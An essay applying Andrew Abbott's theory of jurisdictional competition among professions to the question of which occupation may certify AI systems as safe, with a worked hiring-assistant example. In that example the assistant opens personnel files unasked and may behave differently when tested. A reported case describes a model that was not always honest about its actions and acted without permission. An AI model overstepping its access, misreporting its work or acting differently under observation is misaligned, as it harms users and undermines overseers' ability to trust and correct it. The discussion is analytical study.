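# Jurisdictional competition among occupations: Abbott's system of professions and the contest to certify AI as safe

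## What Abbott set out to explain

The sociology of professions studies how some occupations, above all medicine and law, come to control work that outsiders may do only under supervision or not at all. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott drew on the history of expert work in England, France and the United States to argue that occupations gain and lose that control by competing with one another. His theory bears on the question of which occupation is entitled to declare an AI system safe. Most people know whom to ask whether a company's accounts are in order, but several groups offer to judge the safety of AI systems, and none has persuaded the others to step aside. The book predates this contest by decades, so interpreting the contest in Abbott's terms means applying his theory, not reporting his findings.

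Declaring an AI system safe can involve different acts that are easily confused. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. For example, a researcher might ask a model a thousand times for help breaking into a computer network and count how often it complies. The count is evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough to release. An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria that ends in an opinion. An outsider might check whether a company ran every test its own policy requires, then state in writing whether it did. A certification is a statement, on which others may rely, that a system or the organisation behind it meets a stated standard. This reliance is important because a hospital that buys a certified system will probably not repeat the tests, and if the system later harms a patient, the hospital will cite the certificate.

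Five parties claim some say in certifying AI as safe. AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models and decide when to release them. Safety researchers study how such models fail and what large-scale harm they could do, and many work for the AI companies. Ethicists ask whom a system treats unfairly, who should answer for the harm, and whether anyone should build it at all. Auditors, from large accounting firms to small specialist ones, sell independent examinations. Regulators are public officials who write or enforce rules, and some can keep a product off the market.

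### The theories he answered

Sociologists had been trying to define a profession for half a century before Abbott's book. *The Professions* (1933), by Alexander Carr-Saunders and Paul Wilson, surveyed British occupations to find what the established ones had in common, and later writers turned such common features into a test. A typical version, given in *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013), requires a knowledge base, autonomy, an association, a code of ethics, and high pay and status. Textbooks called occupations that fell short "semi-professions", including social work, teaching, nursing and librarianship. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998), a lecture he first gave to American librarians in 1993, Abbott suspected that the label had more to do with how many women worked in these occupations than with the kind of work they did.

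A list of traits doesn't explain how an occupation acquires them, so other sociologists put the traits in order. Harold Wilensky argued in 1964 that people first do the work full time, then found a training school, then form an association, then win a licensing law, and finally write a code of ethics. Ten years earlier, Theodore Caplow had proposed a different order, in which the association comes first, followed by a new name for the occupation, a code of ethics, and a long political campaign for legal protection. Their disagreement about where the code of ethics belongs is some reason to doubt that a fixed order exists.

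Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of the mid-century, was more interested in what the associations and codes were for. A patient can't judge a doctor's advice and has to trust it, so the doctor can abuse that trust. Parsons held that licences, associations and ethics codes make it reasonable for the patient to trust the doctor anyway. His account applies fairly easily to AI, since few people who use a model can check a claim about its safety.

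By the 1970s, a group of critics had taken a less favourable view of the same institutions. Terence Johnson treated a profession as an arrangement in which the suppliers of a service, rather than its buyers, decide what the buyers need. Eliot Freidson, who studied medicine, stressed doctors' freedom from outside control and their dominance over other health workers, both of which depended on state support. Jeffrey Berlant used Max Weber's ideas about monopoly to explain the rise of medicine in Britain and the United States. Magali Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) made the case most fully. *Overlapping Ecologies* (Liu, 2016) summarizes the view of market-control theorists such as Larson, who describe a would-be profession as trying to control both the training and licensing of practitioners and the services they then sell. If it succeeds, it converts scarce knowledge into income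 and status. Larson would see a licensing examination as a way to keep competitors out, whereas Parsons would see it as a protection for the client.

### What the earlier theories left out

Abbott objected that all of them study one profession at a time, look at its outward forms, and leave out the work and the occupations competing for it. Liu lists the hidden assumptions that Abbott found in the literature on professionalization: a profession develops in one direction and independently of other professions, its members are much alike, its organisation and claims matter more than its daily work, and occupations become professions in the same way in every period.

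In the lecture to the librarians, Abbott compared the usual picture of how occupations become professions to an escalator. The occupation steps on, passes the school, the association, the examinations, the licence and the ethics code, and gets off at the top as a full profession. Librarians had followed this path for a century and were no nearer to the top. His explanation was that "There is no escalator." Licences do not protect an occupation when new knowledge changes its work or when another occupation takes part of the work away. He offered American medicine as proof that even a full profession is not secure. Medicine still had its schools, licences and code of ethics, but most doctors, he said, had become salaried employees, insurers and governments set their fees, and malpractice lawyers disciplined them more than their own boards did.

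Abbott knew psychiatry better than most professions. He worked in the research and evaluation department of Manteno State Hospital, a public mental hospital in Illinois, from 1973 to 1978 while he was a graduate student, and his 1982 dissertation traced how American psychiatry became a profession. As Abbott told the librarians, in the early twentieth century psychiatrists left the mental hospitals where their profession began and took over outpatients from the neurologists. They also pushed into criminal justice, which some of them wanted to turn into a mental health system, and so came into conflict with lawyers, social workers and psychologists as well. A historian who studied only psychiatry's schools and examinations would miss most of this, including the effect on the neurologists.

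Everett Hughes, a Chicago sociologist of an earlier generation, had focused on work before Abbott did. He described occupations as bundles of tasks and noticed that a profession secures its position partly by handing unwanted tasks to others. Abbott added an emphasis on rivalry and tried to measure it. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott 1986), he read the reports of lawyers' associations and some of the legal press in England (1870–1940) and two American states (1910–50), and counted the complaints about unqualified people doing lawyers' work. He recorded the kind of work and the alleged intruder in each complaint. He found that American lawyers competed mainly with corporations and English lawyers with the state.

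A complaint is an indirect measure, since lawyers might complain loudest about rivals who took little of their work. Abbott compared the complaints with other figures on legal practice and found the two roughly proportional. He also conceded that a profession can lose work without a visible fight. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' association, said that the commercial business of the City of London had practically left the High Court because merchants tired of delay and expense had set up their own arbitration. Abbott found little evidence that the lawyers ever seriously attacked the arbitrators. Anyone who looks only for open disputes will miss cases like this. The same could happen with AI if buyers stopped asking one group for its opinion and started asking another.

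Abbott's theory is difficult to apply here because its competitors are occupations, whereas an AI company employs several occupations and a regulator acts for the state. Liu objects that the 1988 theory treats clients and the state as passive surroundings with little power to shape the contest. This criticism seems fair, and Abbott later revised the theory to give governments a larger part. But in his own count of complaints, the lawyers' main rivals were corporations and the state, so his evidence, if not quite his theory, provides a precedent for counting AI companies and regulators among the competitors.

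### Professions, crafts and car mechanics

Abbott deliberately defines a profession loosely, as an exclusive occupational group that applies somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases. The definition doesn't require a licence, an association or a code of ethics. "Exclusive" means that the group keeps outsiders from doing the work, or tries to. Abbott says "somewhat abstract" because how much abstraction a group needs depends on its rivals at the time, and there is no absolute standard.

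Abstraction here means the general knowledge from which practical techniques follow. Abbott used it to distinguish professions from crafts. Members of a craft know a technique and guard that knowledge, whereas a profession controls the abstractions that generate the technique and can therefore leave the technique to other workers without losing control of the task. His example was the car mechanic. Mechanics have a skill that their customers lack, and they may be certified, but what they know is how to fix cars. Abbott would have called them a profession if they had absorbed the relevant parts of engineering and tried, on the basis of that general knowledge, to take over the repair of every internal combustion engine.

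Abbott argued that abstract knowledge helps an occupation compete with others. *The professions as an object of study*, a 2008 blog essay on his work, reproduces the passage in which he explains why. Any occupation can get a licence, as beauticians have, or write an ethics code, as estate agents have. But "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks", fend off intruders and seize new problems. He noted that medicine had recently seized alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity. A general theory of disease allowed doctors to redescribe a drinker or a restless child as a patient. Much of Abbott's book covers how a group carries out such a claim in practice, through diagnosis, inference and treatment.

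The contrast gives a rough way to distinguish the groups competing to certify AI as safe. Someone who is very good at getting a model to do forbidden things has a valuable craft in Abbott's sense. A group with an accepted general account of why models misbehave could decide which tests count, delegate the testing, and claim authority over the next kind of system before anyone had built it. Safety researchers could follow the escalator by founding an association, setting an examination and writing a code. These steps would do no harm, but on Abbott's view they would not stop an accounting firm or an AI company's own engineers from taking over the job of judging whether AI is safe.

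### Jurisdiction and the cost of someone else's gain

The groups fight over what Abbott called jurisdiction, the recognised link between an occupation and a task it controls. A task here is a human problem open to expert service, such as an illness, a disputed will, or the question of whether an AI system is safe. The link exists only to the extent that other people accept it, so a group may be fully competent at a task and still have no jurisdiction over it. For example, an experienced nurse may recognise an illness before the doctor does, but the diagnosis is still the doctor's to make.

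Cox and Corrall describe jurisdiction as exclusive control over areas of work, and this exclusiveness makes the professions a system. If only one group can hold a task, another can usually gain it only by taking it from the first, so the loss can't be explained by studying the losing group alone. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, contrasts Abbott with Freidson and Larson on this point. Freidson looked for threats to a profession in the state, its clients or the owners of capital, and Larson in the struggle for a market, while Abbott looked to neighbouring professions. Abbott called the history of disputes over jurisdiction "the real, the determining history of the professions."

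Abbott's lecture to the librarians shows how crowded the field was in the early twentieth century. Bankers' title insurance companies were taking from American lawyers the right to guarantee who owned a piece of land. The lawyers took bill collecting from the individuals who had lived by it, and fought the accountants to a draw over who could advise on the new income tax. Accountants and engineers each wanted to run the big manufacturing companies, but both lost to the sales departments. The clergy, short of their traditional work, helped create social work as a profession, but the social workers then rejected them as amateurs.

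One group's gain is usually another's loss, but a task may be new, so that nobody has to give it up. Two groups may also settle a dispute by dividing the work or by placing one under the other's supervision. Critics have thought Abbott underrated such arrangements. Terence Johnson, whose own theory Abbott had criticised, complained in 1989 of an "obsession with competition", and Liu agrees that the theory neglects cooperation and exchange. Cox and Corrall wonder whether its emphasis on survival of the fittest belongs to the 1980s, before employers began to talk so much about partnership. Abbott's approach tends to treat talk of collaboration as cover for a claim on somebody else's work. This interpretation is sometimes correct, but it is hard to disprove.

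How far the criticism applies to AI probably depends on whether groups are evaluating models or certifying them. Any number of groups can evaluate the same model, and each adds evidence without making the others' results less valuable. Certification leaves less room for several groups, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, or a court deciding who was careless, needs to know whose statement counts. If it accepts an auditor's certificate as decisive, the company's own assurance that the system is safe loses most of its value, even if the company ran better tests.

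## How a body of knowledge becomes a claim to a task

A hospital will take a group's word that an AI system is safe only if it believes the group's knowledge fits the problem. In the second chapter of *The System of Professions*, on professional work, Abbott explains how occupations create this belief. He starts with the task and then follows what practitioners do with a case once a client brings it to them.

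### What a rival can change

Every task has what Abbott calls objective qualities, meaning facts that are hard to argue away. Some are natural, like the weather for meteorologists or the body for doctors. Others come from technology or organisation, as when computers create work for programmers and hospitals create work for administrators. A task also has subjective qualities, which come from how the occupation that currently holds it defines it. It is a fact that a boy can't sit still in class, but calling this a disorder, hyperactivity, is a definition that implies a view of what causes the trouble and who should deal with it.

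A task's objective and subjective qualities can both change, but rivals have power mainly over the subjective ones. In his lecture to the librarians, Abbott recalled that the rise of industry created work for engineers and that the decline of the railways destroyed work for several professions. No competing occupation caused either change by argument. A rival can, however, offer another definition of the same facts, and may take over the task if clients, courts or employers prefer that definition. The objective qualities limit how far this can go, because a broken leg still needs setting even if someone redefines it as a spiritual problem.

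The distinction applies fairly easily to AI. A model that sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug does so regardless of what people call the error. But people can disagree about whether the error is an engineering fault, an injustice to patients who can't afford a doctor, or a breach of a legal duty, and each answer favours a different occupation's claim to the task.

### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

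Abbott divides professional work into three acts. Diagnosis classifies a case, treatment prescribes what to do about it, and inference connects the two when the connection isn't obvious.

Diagnosis has two steps. The practitioner first assembles a picture of the case, which Abbott calls colligation, using rules about which evidence is relevant and how much ambiguity is tolerable. She then matches that picture to a problem her profession recognises, which he calls classification. Suppose a man tells a lawyer that his marriage is ending. The lawyer asks about the house, the children and the dates, and mostly ignores his grief. A psychotherapist would ask about the grief and ignore the house. To each, the case would seem to have belonged to her profession all along, because she had discarded whatever didn't fit.

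One profession can make use of what another discards. If a man is still miserable after a lawyer has handled his divorce, a therapist can argue that the divorce was the smaller part of his problem. A profession is also vulnerable when its list of problems is muddled. A 2019 reviewer of Abbott noticed that librarians and other information professionals had no agreed definition of their field, and thought Abbott would have warned them that this left them open to attack. People who test AI systems have a similar difficulty, since they call a model "safe" if it won't insult anyone, but also if it won't help to build a weapon.

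Often a diagnosis leads straight to a treatment, and the practitioner has little to reason about. When it doesn't, the practitioner has to use inference. Abbott distinguishes two kinds, depending on whether the practitioner gets a second chance. A doctor whose patient is stable can try a drug, watch what happens, and use the result to rule out some possible causes. A trial lawyer can't run the trial again, so she has to plan her whole argument beforehand and anticipate her opponent's replies.

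A group's claim to a task is weaker if the work involves too little inference or too much. Once a rulebook gives the right response to every case, anyone who can read it can do the work, at lower pay. In Abbott's history of librarianship, cataloguing was once an esoteric skill, but librarians codified it, and it passed to the clerical workers beneath them. At the other extreme, if a practitioner says that every case is unique and that she can reach an answer only by judgment, outsiders can't tell her skill from guesswork, and she'll have trouble explaining to students what they are supposed to learn. The strongest position is in between, where most cases are plainly within the group's competence but enough of them are too hard to settle from a rulebook.

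Treatment returns the case to the client, and other people often carry it out. A doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist dispenses it, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Delegation saves the doctor time, but it also gives the pharmacist and nurse experience they might later use to support a claim of their own.

Measurable results similarly bring both a benefit and a risk. A surgeon whose patients survive can prove her worth to people who know nothing about surgery. But those people can also use survival rates to rank surgeons, and a rival with a better rate can use it to take her patients. A group whose results nobody can measure is safer from such comparisons, but it may struggle to show that its treatment has any effect.

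Abbott's three acts can also describe the work of judging an AI system, though he never applied them to it. An evaluator diagnoses a model when she chooses which tests count and decides, say, that the results show a serious ability to help computer intruders. She has to infer how the model will behave in use, since a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently once a customer connects it to his email and bank account. The treatment might be more training, a filter on the model's answers, or a decision not to release it.

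Almost any careful office worker could issue a certificate that only records whether a company has completed a checklist, because it requires so little inference. But if a certificate depends on a researcher's hunch, a buyer has nothing to examine. A company that reports a lower rate of harmful answers has evidence that its treatment worked, but customers can then compare its rate with a competitor's without asking a safety researcher, and they may not notice that the two companies used different questions.

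### What academic knowledge adds

Medical students learn anatomy by systems of the body, but patients come to a doctor with symptoms such as pain, which aren't sorted that way. Abbott distinguishes the knowledge that professors arrange by its own logic from the knowledge that practitioners use, which they arrange by the cases they see and the treatments they have. He thinks the public tends to overlook this difference. Patients assume that a prescription follows directly from science, when the doctor may be making a reasonable guess from a few symptoms.

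This mistaken belief helps the profession. Academics give the profession legitimacy by showing that its work is rigorous and logical, which connects it to values people already respect. In modern societies, these are mostly the values of science and rationality, and the legitimacy would weaken if clients stopped caring about them. Academics also supply new diagnoses and treatments, without which a profession would have to keep defending the same methods while its rivals improved theirs. They also train recruits. Long theoretical training makes a profession hard to enter, but if it has little to do with practice, a rival may be able to produce competent workers sooner.

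Professions also have an organisational advantage over crafts, which *Theory and the Professions* (Freidson, 1989) describes. Crafts train people on the job, whereas professions train them in schools, which need full-time teachers. Because these teachers don't have to earn their living from clients, they have time for research. A profession can therefore produce its own innovations, while a craft has to keep defending itself against innovations from outsiders.

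Safety researchers have only part of this advantage. Many of them work at AI companies, so a company whose model is being judged may also have produced the methods for judging it. The methods may be good, but a buyer who wants an independent opinion has some reason to ask who developed them.

### Redefining a rival's problem

Abstraction lets a group claim work it has never done. In a passage that the 2019 review reproduces, Abbott treats this power to expand as part of what defines a profession, since any occupation can fight to keep the work it already has. A group usually expands by reduction, arguing that its rival's problem is really one of the kind it already handles.

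For example, a teacher may regard a restless schoolboy as badly behaved and keep him in after class. A doctor with a general theory of attention calls the same behaviour a symptom, and if the school accepts her description, the teacher's punishments begin to look like a failure to deal with the cause. The teacher still has the boy in class every day, but she now refers him to the doctor and follows the doctor's advice. The doctor can claim the task without knowing more than the teacher about running a classroom, because she has a category broad enough to include the boy and a treatment that seems to follow from it.

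A group can also extend its claim gradually. Psychiatrists already had charge of the insane when some of them argued that ordinary nervousness could develop into insanity if left untreated, which gave them a reason to see people who had been taking their troubles to ministers. This kind of argument is hard to refute, because if the patient stays well, the psychiatrist can say she caught the problem in time.

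Abbott thinks there is a best level of abstraction for an occupation's knowledge, and that it depends on what the competitors have. Knowledge that applies to every task doesn't give a group a special claim to any one of them. Probability theory is useful in every test of an AI model, but it's just as useful in testing seeds or aspirin, so statisticians can't say that AI safety is naturally theirs. Knowledge can also be too concrete. The exact wording that gets one model to explain how to pick a lock loses most of its value when the company fixes that model. To hold the task for long, a group would need knowledge general enough to cover the next model and specific enough to indicate what to do about it.

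### Drinking as sin, crime and disease

Heavy drinking, which Abbott listed among medicine's recent acquisitions, illustrates the whole process. Its objective core has hardly changed. Alcohol intoxicates anyone who drinks enough, and, as a 1981 article in Christianity Today notes, some people seem able to drink moderately all their lives while others become addicted. Clergy, courts and doctors have each defined this problem differently, and each definition made different evidence relevant.

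*Disease Concept of Alcoholism and Drug Abuse*, an encyclopedia article, says that for most of recorded history people regarded excessive drinking as a wilful act that led to further sins. *The Ethical Problem in Alcoholism*, a chapter written for pastors, describes the strictest version of this view, in which alcoholism begins as the sin of drinking, ends as a sinful habit, and is never a genuine sickness. A minister who held this view would examine the drinker's conduct and conscience, classify the drinking as sin, try to infer whether the drinker's remorse was sincere, and prescribe repentance and abstinence. This definition gave the clergy authority over the drinker's whole way of life and let them blame relapse on the drinker's will rather than on the treatment.

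The legal view of drinking is narrower. Pittman, Staudenmeier and Kaplan, in *Alcohol and other drugs*, discuss how the state controls some of the consequences of drinking, such as public drunkenness and driving with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. A police officer needs evidence about one person at one time, and doesn't have to assess that person's moral or medical condition. With a blood test, classification means reading a number, and very little inference remains. The treatment is a fine, a ban or a jail sentence. Defining drinking as a crime gave police and courts the power to deal with drinkers who didn't want help, which neither ministers nor doctors had by themselves. But the results were easy to count and often unimpressive, because many of the same people came back.

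The idea that heavy drinking is a disease has competed with the moral view since the early nineteenth century. According to Christianity Today, the American Association for the Cure of Inebriates declared drunkenness a disease in that century, and the American Medical Association approved the disease concept in the 1950s. A doctor asks how long and how much the patient has drunk, what happens when he stops, and what damage the alcohol has done. She may infer whether the drinking causes his depression or the depression causes his drinking. She can then prescribe supervised withdrawal, drugs or a stay in hospital. The disease definition gave doctors a large new group of patients and a reason to study them. Like the clergy's definition, it also let the professional explain relapse without taking the blame, because relapse is expected in a chronic illness.

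The redefinition persuaded many in the occupation it threatened. *The Ethical Problem in Alcoholism* reports that only a very small minority of the ministers in a survey still held the strict view of drinking as sin, and it rejects that view by appealing to scientific evidence. Ministers went on counselling drinkers, but some now justified this work in another profession's terms, which is close to what Abbott's theory would predict.

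Courts gave up less. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold Leroy Powell's conviction for being drunk in public, although a psychiatrist had testified that he was a chronic alcoholic who drank under a compulsion. In the lead opinion, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that doctors didn't agree on what it meant to call alcoholism a disease, and that there were too few places to treat the people courts would have to release. In Abbott's terms, Marshall was attacking medicine's classification and its treatment. Thirteen years later, the *Christianity Today* article similarly called the disease theory poorly defined, even though it dominated American research and treatment.

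Doctors didn't get all of the treatment either. Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members help one another stay sober, needs no doctor to run its meetings. So medicine gained considerable authority to define alcoholism but less control over how it is treated. Abbott's concepts make sense of this outcome, but nobody could have used them to predict it in 1870. The 2019 reviewer of Abbott came to the same conclusion about the whole theory. It has many interacting factors and no formula for weighing them, so it may help predict where a contest will occur, but not who will win.

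### How much depends on knowledge

Many occupations treat sore backs and stiff necks, so this work is a good test of Abbott's emphasis on abstract knowledge. Norris (2001), in *How 'we' are different from 'them'*, studied how medical specialists, general practitioners, physiotherapists, chiropractors, osteopaths, massage therapists and others divided the work in New Zealand. She examined the rhetoric that individual practitioners used to distinguish their occupation from the others, rather than the campaigns of their associations. Nicholls (2025), in *Neo-functionalism*, a chapter of a workbook for physiotherapists, reads her findings as support for Abbott, because relations between competing professions, rather than claims to scientific knowledge, defined professional identity in practice.

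Norris's evidence seems to fit Abbott's view that occupations define themselves against their neighbours, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that abstract knowledge determines which of them survive. If a massage therapist can keep a distinct place by explaining how she differs from a physiotherapist, she may not need a general theory of the spine. Abbott could reply that people draw boundaries differently in the treatment room and in front of a legislature, and that abstraction counts for more in front of a legislature. Norris's evidence can't settle this because it covers what practitioners say about their rivals, not whether patients or insurers believed them. Rivalry and the way practitioners describe a problem still matter, but how much abstraction contributes is less certain.

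Freidson's essay appeared a year after Abbott's book and mentions it only in a footnote, as an important recent work on jurisdiction. Freidson agrees that formal, abstract knowledge separates professions from crafts, but denies that this knowledge gives them any power of their own. "Knowledge and skill can influence others, but only if others believe in their value", he writes, and so an occupation needs an organised association to persuade those who do have power, above all the state. The association argues that the work is important and dangerous in the wrong hands, that lay people can't judge it, and, with the help of a code of ethics, that its members won't abuse a monopoly.

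Abbott was right that a code of ethics doesn't stop a rival from taking over the work. But Freidson gives a good reason why occupations keep writing codes, which suggests that Abbott dismissed them too quickly. A safety researcher with an excellent theory of why models misbehave would still have to convince a legislature that she wouldn't sell a favourable opinion.

Freidson also thinks that the number and strength of a profession's clients affect how much control it has over its work. He cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, who found that the prestigious lawyers serving large corporations had less power over their clients than the less prestigious lawyers serving individuals and small businesses. A corporation knows what it wants and can take its business elsewhere. The firms that train the most capable AI models are few, rich and technically expert, so an auditor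 who depends on their fees is probably in a similar position to the corporate lawyers. Her clients may decide what she gets to examine, however abstract her knowledge is.

Freidson's most serious challenge to Abbott's second chapter concerns evidence. He complains that sociologists know a fair amount about professional associations, schools and bodies of knowledge, but much less about practice, which is the ultimate test of a profession's claims. Associations, trade journals and memoirs are poor substitutes for an outsider who watches the work and interviews the people doing it. Abbott's account of diagnosis, inference and treatment is a claim about practice, so it needs this sort of evidence more than any other part of his theory. An observer can still usefully look for all three, but Abbott's chapter can't establish by itself whether practitioners reason in this way or only describe their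 reasoning this way afterwards.

In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), the sociologist Gil Eyal argues that sociologists should study expertise separately from experts. His example is the steep rise in autism diagnoses in the United States. Eyal starts with the decision, around 1970, to stop sending so many children with intellectual disabilities to large institutions, whereas someone following Abbott would look for the profession that won jurisdiction over autism. More of these children then lived at home, where parents watched them closely and worked with psychologists and therapists to help them. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Eyal attributes the change to new relations among parents, therapists, researchers and activists rather than to new knowledge or skills among the experts. Doctors took parents' observations more seriously, and diagnoses of autism rose while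 diagnoses of childhood schizophrenia, which required clinical treatment without the parents, declined.

Eyal therefore locates expertise in a network that includes people, devices, concepts and places. Both a mother and the checklist she fills in at home are part of it. Such a network can become stronger by sharing its methods with outsiders, whereas Abbott expects a group to gain strength by excluding them. Eyal seems to be right about this, at least for autism. If therapists had kept parents out of the treatment, they would have had fewer treatment hours, less information about the child, and fewer allies.

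In the lecture to the librarians, Abbott said that expertise can reside in things and organisations as well as in people. His examples of things were printed legal forms, calculating machines and published formulas for compound interest. He didn't think things threatened professions much, because they took over only routine work and couldn't change themselves. Organisations worried him more, because they could handle work of any complexity, including work too large for a single practitioner, such as designing a skyscraper, and outsiders often controlled them. But he treated things and organisations as competitors of the professions or as tools the professions used, while Eyal treats them as part of the expertise itself. Abbott's reason for discounting things also looks weaker now that AI companies use some models to test others.

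The part of Abbott's account that survives is the question of who may give the official answer. Parents may notice the signs of autism and provide much of the therapy, but a school or an insurer will usually want a diagnosis signed by a doctor or a psychologist. Eyal explains how that diagnosis became possible, and Abbott explains why it matters who signs it. With AI, the work and the authority to give the official answer are likely to be divided in the same way. A thorough evaluation needs access to the model, computing power, testing software, and people who know the hospital or bank where the system will run, and no single occupation has all of these. An auditor could win the exclusive right to sign the certificate and still depend on the AI company for most of the evidence.

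## Rival accounts of what makes an AI system safe

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes its definition of safety from safety science, which studies how engineered systems cause harm and how to prevent it. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Engineers who build railways and power stations use this definition, which is narrower than the one people now use for AI. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Designers can rarely eliminate it, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. No universal standard exists for that decision, which depends on the industry and the use and involves a value judgment.

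Some writers argue that the word "safety" has spread in two directions in AI, a process that the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep. It has spread sideways to new kinds of harm, including biased hiring, damage to democracy and human extinction, and downwards to milder harms, such as low mood in people who rely on a chatbot for company. They attribute much of this to the technology itself, because a program that talks to millions of people can do kinds of harm that a railway signal can't. In Abbott's terms, the objective qualities of the task changed, and the parties now compete over the subjective ones. Each extension of the word gives another occupation a reason to seek a role in deciding what is safe.

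Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, sort competing definitions of the field into three views. The harm view includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The catastrophe view limits the field to disasters that future systems might cause, or at least puts them first. The engineering view includes only research that uses safety engineers' methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They find that researchers often profess the harm view but act on the catastrophe view. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety also mixes these two views, defining the field by accidents, misuse and other harms and then adding a particular concern with existential risk.

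How safety is defined affects people's careers. An ethicist who studies biased hiring counts as a safety researcher on the harm view and a marginal figure on the catastrophe view. On the engineering view, she is an outsider unless she changes her methods.

### Five ways to examine the same model

The table applies Abbott's scheme to a typical member of each of the five parties. This is a simplification, since many company engineers care about fairness and many ethicists can write code.

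| Party | What it takes the problem to be | What it accepts as evidence | What it prescribes | Whom that entitles to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineers | A product that does things its designers didn't intend | Test results, records of real use, attacks by the company's own testers | More training, filters, tighter limits on what the model can reach | The people who built the system and can see inside it |
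| Safety researchers | A capable model that could cause or assist large-scale harm, perhaps while hiding its abilities | Tests of dangerous abilities, experiments that tempt the model to cheat, study of its internal workings | Safeguards that match the model's abilities, and delay until they exist | People who study how models fail |
| Ethicists | Harm and power that fall unfairly on some people | Results for each social group, the history of the data, the testimony of those affected | Redesign with those people, a right of appeal, or no system at all | People who understand the setting, including those who live with the results |
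| Auditors | A gap between what a standard requires and what an organisation did | Documents, records, interviews, samples they can check themselves | Correction of the gap and a published opinion | Independent examiners with training in checking claims |
| Regulators | A breach of a legal duty, or a risk the law forbids | Company filings, incident reports, inspections, proof that would satisfy a court | Orders, fines, conditions of sale, a ban | Officials with legal authority |

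The parties also draw different inferences from the same evidence. An engineer can call an unreliable model safe if its surroundings are reliable enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post by the maker of ChatGPT, describes several layers of protection, so that when one fails another may catch the problem. During training, the company relies heavily on sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict what a model can reach. As a model gains wider access, safety depends more on the model behaving well.

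Safety researchers are less willing to infer a model's future behaviour from its past behaviour, so they pay more attention to what it could do. AI companies have adopted part of this approach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in its original 2024 review used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

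*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) explains that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethicists trace it to old inequalities outside the model that the system reproduces and enlarges. A better objective would satisfy the safety researchers, but the ethicists would also want to know who chose it.

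An auditor in the strict sense has no account of safety of her own and takes her criteria from whoever wrote the standard, but she does have a view about where to look. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want auditors to examine how a company made a model as well as the model itself, because someone can tamper with the training data in ways that no test of the finished product would detect. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because the end result doesn't show whether it is safe.

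A regulator starts from a category in a statute, and companies build their own procedures around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in Californian law and systemic risks as defined in European Union law. If a legislature rewrote either definition, the company's staff would look for different risks.

### A hiring assistant that can also write code

Suppose an AI company sells a model as a hiring assistant that reads job applications, ranks candidates and drafts letters to them. The model can also write and run programs, which helps it search an employer's records.

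The company publishes four results. From a set of past applications by similarly qualified people, the assistant shortlisted 20 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women. Its filters blocked all 1,000 requests for help breaking into a computer network. With the filters off, it wrote a working break-in program in 3 of 100 attempts. In 2 of 1,000 trial runs, it opened personnel files that nobody had asked it to open. All five parties accept these figures.

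The company's engineer compares the assistant with its previous version, which had a gap of six points between men and women. She traces the unwanted file-opening to a permission that hiring doesn't require, removes it, and repeats the thousand runs without a recurrence. She considers the assistant safe enough to sell because it is better than the previous version and the known fault is gone.

The safety researcher agrees that the repair works, but those two runs worry him more than her, because the model went beyond its instructions and the permission only determined how far it got. He also gives more weight to the 3 successes in 100 than to the 1,000 refusals, because users find ways around filters and the model still has the ability. He doesn't think the model is safe yet, and he wants the company to switch off the code-writing until he has watched it in a sealed network and checked whether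 it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The ethicist pays little attention to the code. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply for jobs through the assistant, 3,000 fewer women than men reach a shortlist, and the women left out won't know why. She asks how the model learned to identify a good candidate and finds that it was trained on employers' past decisions. Halving the gap doesn't satisfy her, because its measure of merit would still be those decisions. She wants applicants to be able to appeal to a person, and she would keep the product off the market until they can.

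The auditor checks the company against its written policy, which requires a bias test, a security test and a record of every unrequested action. She inspects the records, repeats a sample of the tests and finds everything in order. The policy sets no limit on the gap between men and women, so the gap doesn't affect her opinion that the company complied.

Suppose the regulator works under a law that presumes discrimination when one sex's success rate falls below 80 per cent of the other's. Here the figure is 85 per cent. The model also writes a working break-in program 3 times in 100, which is far from catastrophic under the law. The regulator may dislike the product but has no grounds to stop its sale.

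None of the parties has disputed any of the numbers. Much of their disagreement arose in colligation, when each left out most of what the others thought important. They could still disagree if each studied all four results, because they would accept different amounts of risk. An employer who hears "safe enough", "compliant" and "lawful" might conclude that all three parties consider the assistant safe, although the auditor and the regulator never said so.

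People who agree that biased hiring is a safety problem may still classify it differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, classed discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidents, along with self-driving car crashes. Fearnley and Habli, who cite its report, list biased hiring as a systemic injustice. An engineer can fix the cause of an accident, but people who have suffered an injustice may also want redress, which correcting the model doesn't provide.

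In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of the kind of finding the safety researcher makes. The company's head of safety systems said the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Both faults resemble the hiring assistant's two stray runs more than its shortlist. It is unknown whether a gap between men and women would also have stopped the release.

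### The safety case

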